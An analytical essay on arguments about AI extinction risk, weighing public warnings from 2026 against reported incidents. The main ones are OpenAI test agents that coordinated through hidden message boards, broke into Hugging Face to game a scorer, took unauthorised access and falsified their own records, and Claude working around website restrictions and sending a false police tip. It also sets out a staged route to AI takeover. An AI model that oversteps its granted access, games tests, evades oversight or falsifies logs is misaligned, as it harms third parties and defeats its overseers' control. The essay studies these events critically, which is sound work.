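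The proofs also count against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already done. In mathematics, a gap in ability can close within months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the benchmark's hardest questions in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88 per cent. Anyone who expects AI to keep lacking research judgement needs to explain why it won't improve in the same way. People learn research judgement without a reliable way to check their answers, so the lack of one can't be an absolute barrier for AI, though it is a reason to expect slower progress.

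### Which links have been observed

A paper from December 2025 compared *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the record from 2023 to 2025. It found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction, and concluded that the danger was speculation inflated by a financial bubble. The paper somewhat overstated the two works' claims, describing both as nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on someone building a superintelligence.

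The paper's finding about self-improvement was reasonable at the time, but developments in 2026 have partly overtaken it. AI now contributes to faster AI progress at a leading company, although the process still depends on human researchers. The paper's description of current models as "narrow" no longer fits systems that prove famous theorems and do a week's programming. Its finding about strategic awareness has also weakened, because leading models often recognise that someone may be testing them, though this is far from pursuing a strategy of their own. The third finding still stands, but it was never likely to be disproved before any harm occurred, because people would learn that misalignment was both lethal and impossible to correct only after it had killed someone and they had failed to correct it. The paper's complaint about the concentration of power in a few companies doesn't depend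 on these findings.

For capability growth, the evidence at the end of 2026 supports these grades:

| Link | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does long programming tasks | Observed | How much carries over to less tidy work |
| AI speeds up research at an AI company | Observed at Anthropic | Whether the pace has risen 1.4 times or twice, and how much of that is due to AI |
| AI invents methods as good as those of human experts | Observed only where a computer can score the result | Whether models newer than those in the tests can do it |
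| AI does all of AI research | Extrapolated | Whether judgement improves as fast as programming |
| Progress keeps accelerating after that | Extrapolated | The value of r and the supply of chips |
| The acceleration continues as far as superintelligence | Extrapolated | Where returns run out |

The extrapolation is much shorter than the one in the steam train comparison because AI, unlike a steam train, already does some of the work that improves it. But Good's argument depends most on the last two links in the extrapolation, which nobody can test until AI does nearly all of the research. If r then turns out to be well above 1, there may be little time to act on the result.

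## The Hugging Face incident and the public warnings of September 2026

Tests of automated research concern only the first step of an extinction scenario. In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI provided evidence about the next three steps. AI agents cheated on a test by attacking a real company, gained access nobody had granted them, and continued for days before anyone stopped them. Two months later a researcher who had just left Anthropic cited the accident on CNN while explaining how AI could kill everyone.

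### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a particular program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and no human directed them to attack anyone outside the test.

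OpenAI had switched off or left out several protections to measure the models' full abilities. The test lacked the standing instructions and filters that discourage misuse of OpenAI's public products, and the second system that reviews what an agent is about to do. OpenAI also did not monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, although it does so for many of its models. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent.

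That persistence mattered because many of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated what the agents did instead of giving up. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

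Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

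OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement.

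Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could redact their report, and their review did not cover the company's safeguards or response. The review therefore independently confirms how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI has explained why nobody stopped them sooner.

### Coxon's route and Hubinger's number

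On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was marketing, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

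CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon the next day. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, Coxon described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons. He said current models were not intelligent enough to cause extinction, but the rate of progress frightened him. His examples were the July break-in and a major mathematical problem that OpenAI's AI had just solved. He thought there was a very real possibility that recursive self-improvement would begin within a year or two, and that the danger Hubinger had written about would follow.

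So Coxon did describe a short route to extinction, in which AI takes over AI research, outgrows its makers, and attacks with biological weapons or through infrastructure. He gave some evidence for the first part, but didn't explain why the system would try to kill people or how a pathogen would reach the isolated communities that posed a problem for RAND's researchers. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", but he didn't give the steps from these abilities to extinction. When an NPR presenter asked how this could happen, the reporter turned to Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* for an answer (WNMU-FM, 2026).

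The science writer Philip Ball thought journalists should have pressed Coxon much harder. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but says that the proper response to the CNN answer was "That's all you've got?" and that he could have made up the same story without any inside knowledge. This is a little unfair, since Coxon had said that the break-in was not itself the danger. But inside knowledge would have been most useful on how close the companies were to self-improvement, and Coxon disclosed none. METR's study of Anthropic supplied some of that information in October.

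Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made a similar complaint with more sympathy. She admired Coxon for giving up his shares and hoped others would speak up. But she objected that he had named no project to shut down and no occasion when executives ignored a warning, which left regulators with nothing to act on.

Ball also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at 10 per cent, which to him "seems plucked out of thin air". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he reports that Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, and that the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's support shows that Hubinger is not an eccentric, but it doesn't explain where the number comes from. Hubinger's figure is more than three times the median specialist's estimate in the 2022 tournament, for a period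 about an eighth as long. He may have good reasons for the difference, but he didn't give a figure for each premise, as Carlsmith did, so readers can't see which step they disagree with.

His job does make him an authority on one of the steps, since few people know more about how well alignment methods work. But it gives him much less knowledge of epidemics or food supplies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has argued that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields they imagine it will come from. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, and compares the insiders' exchange of probabilities to a late-night argument in a dormitory.

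Marcus rejected the date in a post titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called the thread a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies. Marshall takes this to mean that extinction is not implausible on a longer timescale, but Marcus was calling only Coxon's description of the companies plausible.

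### Missing security or dangerous agents

Some critics think the July incident was mainly a failure by OpenAI's staff. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, says "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." She points out that the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the agents a route to the internet. People could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball adds that headlines about AI "going rogue" shift the blame from the company to its product.

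OpenAI's own findings support much of this. When the company later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had tested the barriers beforehand, and the agents got past them through flaws nobody knew about. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

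A rough calculation shows why a hundredfold improvement may not last. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs. Suppose there were 20,000, and that each had a 0.01 per cent chance of starting something like the message board. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 86 per cent

If safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to start one, the chance falls to 2 per cent. With two million agents, it rises back to 86 per cent. The rate for each agent is invented and the agents' choices were not really independent, but in the July runs, too, a single agent started the main message board and hundreds of others joined it. The attack went ahead even though most of the agents never took part.

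Cal Newport, who had compared such warnings to a lecture on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus, argues instead in his second September essay that OpenAI took a fairly ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and released it in large numbers with poor containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He blames the companies' belief that humanity's fate depends on who wins the race to superintelligence, which makes damage along the way seem unimportant. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", thinks even the mayhem is avoidable, and wants governments to intervene.

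One of his readers replied that companies have to test agents in such conditions because criminals and hostile states will run them that way regardless. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't justify running it without monitoring.

Newport's charge of recklessness is also less reassuring than he intends. An extinction scenario needs people to give capable systems too much freedom and too little supervision, and critics have often doubted that competent engineers would. If OpenAI did this for a benchmark score, there is less reason to doubt it. Newport can still say that systems will never become capable enough for such recklessness to cause extinction, but then his optimism depends on the first step of the scenario failing, not on companies acting sensibly.

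### A hazard that nobody has defined

Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling societies and institutions, doesn't think the warnings describe a risk at all in the technical sense. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the harmful event, exposure is the value of what it could destroy, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. In an extinction warning, the exposure is enormous because it includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later. But Benthall says that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard and that the warnings don't specify how humanity is vulnerable to it. His title comes from a phrase used by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon. Benthall wonders which outcomes other than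 extinction could be similarly bad.

He argues that once someone fills in the missing steps, the hazard is something other than AI. If AI helps a person design a supervirus, the virus is what kills people. If such a virus is possible, people would eventually design one without AI, so AI only makes it happen sooner. He concludes that anyone who takes the danger seriously should demand better public health institutions and penalties for making such viruses, whoever or whatever designs them.

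The recommendation is sensible, but AI could change how many people are able to do the work, as well as the date. Suppose each person with the ability has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a virus. With 1,000 such people, the chance of a release is 0.01 per cent a year. With a million, it is 9.5 per cent. Even a delay has value if researchers use it to develop vaccines. Benthall is right, though, that virus experts have to say whether any release could kill everyone, and that work on AI agents won't settle it.

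Hinton gave the BBC a different answer. He argued that AI is itself the hazard, because it would not merely be a tool for some humans to destroy others but would dominate humanity out of its own instinct for survival. Anyone who wonders what life is like for a species that is no longer the cleverest, he said, should "go ask a chicken". The remark makes the loss of control vivid, but it is a poor illustration of extinction. More than 20 billion chickens are alive, far more than there would be without humans. They have no control over what happens to them because people find them useful, which is disempowerment. Benthall also says that Hinton is talking about a different exposure.

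Benthall would study the danger Hinton describes by asking who would pay to run the agents, whether people could sabotage their supplies of energy and parts, and how often humans have managed to dominate each other by technical means. RAND and AI Impacts asked similar questions about an AI's dependence on people, but none of the public warnings in September discussed them.

### Claude on real websites

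Anthropic's model Claude also acted outside a test, as OpenAI's models had. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

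In one case, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say Anthropic AI submitted a "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic informed the police and later published an account of the incident. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

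These actions were trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face and involved no swarm, which makes them useful evidence. Agents apparently often work around obstacles when they should stop, as this happened at two companies and in a small model as well as a leading one. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Many people had wondered why OpenAI didn't take an equally simple step.

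### From a message board to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the fullest account of how the July incident could lead to something much worse. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out separately and gone looking for answers. She was surprised by the scale of the agents' cooperation and that they tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Compared with the cheating known to researchers six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

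A reader asked what the mechanism would be and listed candidates including nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological weapons, most of which seemed out of reach within six months. Cotra then added to her explanation that she expects leading agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, and thinks the later stages could follow from that.

| Stage in Cotra's route | Closest thing in the July incident | What was missing |
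|---|---|---|
| Agents run a hidden operation inside an AI company | They ran the message board and later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | They made little effort to hide from people |
| They undermine the systems meant to catch them | They falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records that investigators examined | The falsifications were small tests, aimed at the scorer |
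| They recruit more capable models to their side | One agent passed its work to another with a larger budget | Nobody saw agents win over a more capable generation of models |
| They control the company's AI development | Nothing comparable | The company would have to hand over most of this work |
| They seize power from governments that depend on them | Nothing comparable | Armies and officials would have to rely on the same systems |

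The route is much more specific than Coxon's, and it begins with real events. However, it ends with a takeover and doesn't extend to anyone dying. The "50 per cent" is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much cooperation or deceit a takeover would need. Cotra is measuring how fast the misbehaviour has grown, and even impressive growth doesn't show how much more a takeover would require.

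The evidence about harmful aims is mixed. The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of the published findings suggest that they wanted to hurt anyone. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part, and one reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another recognised that the attack was unauthorised and paused, but resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

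But the incident is the best evidence so far that AI systems may seek power as a means to other goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Others risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had never asked them to help one another in this way, and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. Uuk and colleagues had criticised earlier studies because their results might not carry over to real use. That criticism is weaker now that agents have attacked a real company's servers, although OpenAI's customers use the models with more safeguards.

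Extinction scenarios usually describe who grants an AI its permissions and why. The July incident changes what they have to explain about access, because the agents obtained important permissions that nobody had granted. But those permissions were all on computers, and a system that can enter a data platform still has no means of running a chemical plant or replacing the people who maintain its chips.

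Eric Schmidt once asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, and the incident gives a partial answer. People noticed in May and again in June but didn't understand what they were seeing. Once they did, in July, they began stopping the runs the same day. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as an early failure that led to repairs. It also meets their condition for such repairs, because the harm was visible and Hugging Face could complain about it. The agents had been trying to fool scoring software and had left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read.

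Cotra thinks that agents concentrating on human investigators could have hidden their tracks far better, and that there may not be such a clear warning next time. Her six months end in February 2027. To test whether agents have the ability by then, researchers can let them attempt it under supervision. Searching a company's systems and finding no hidden operation would be weaker evidence, because a successful one would also go undetected.
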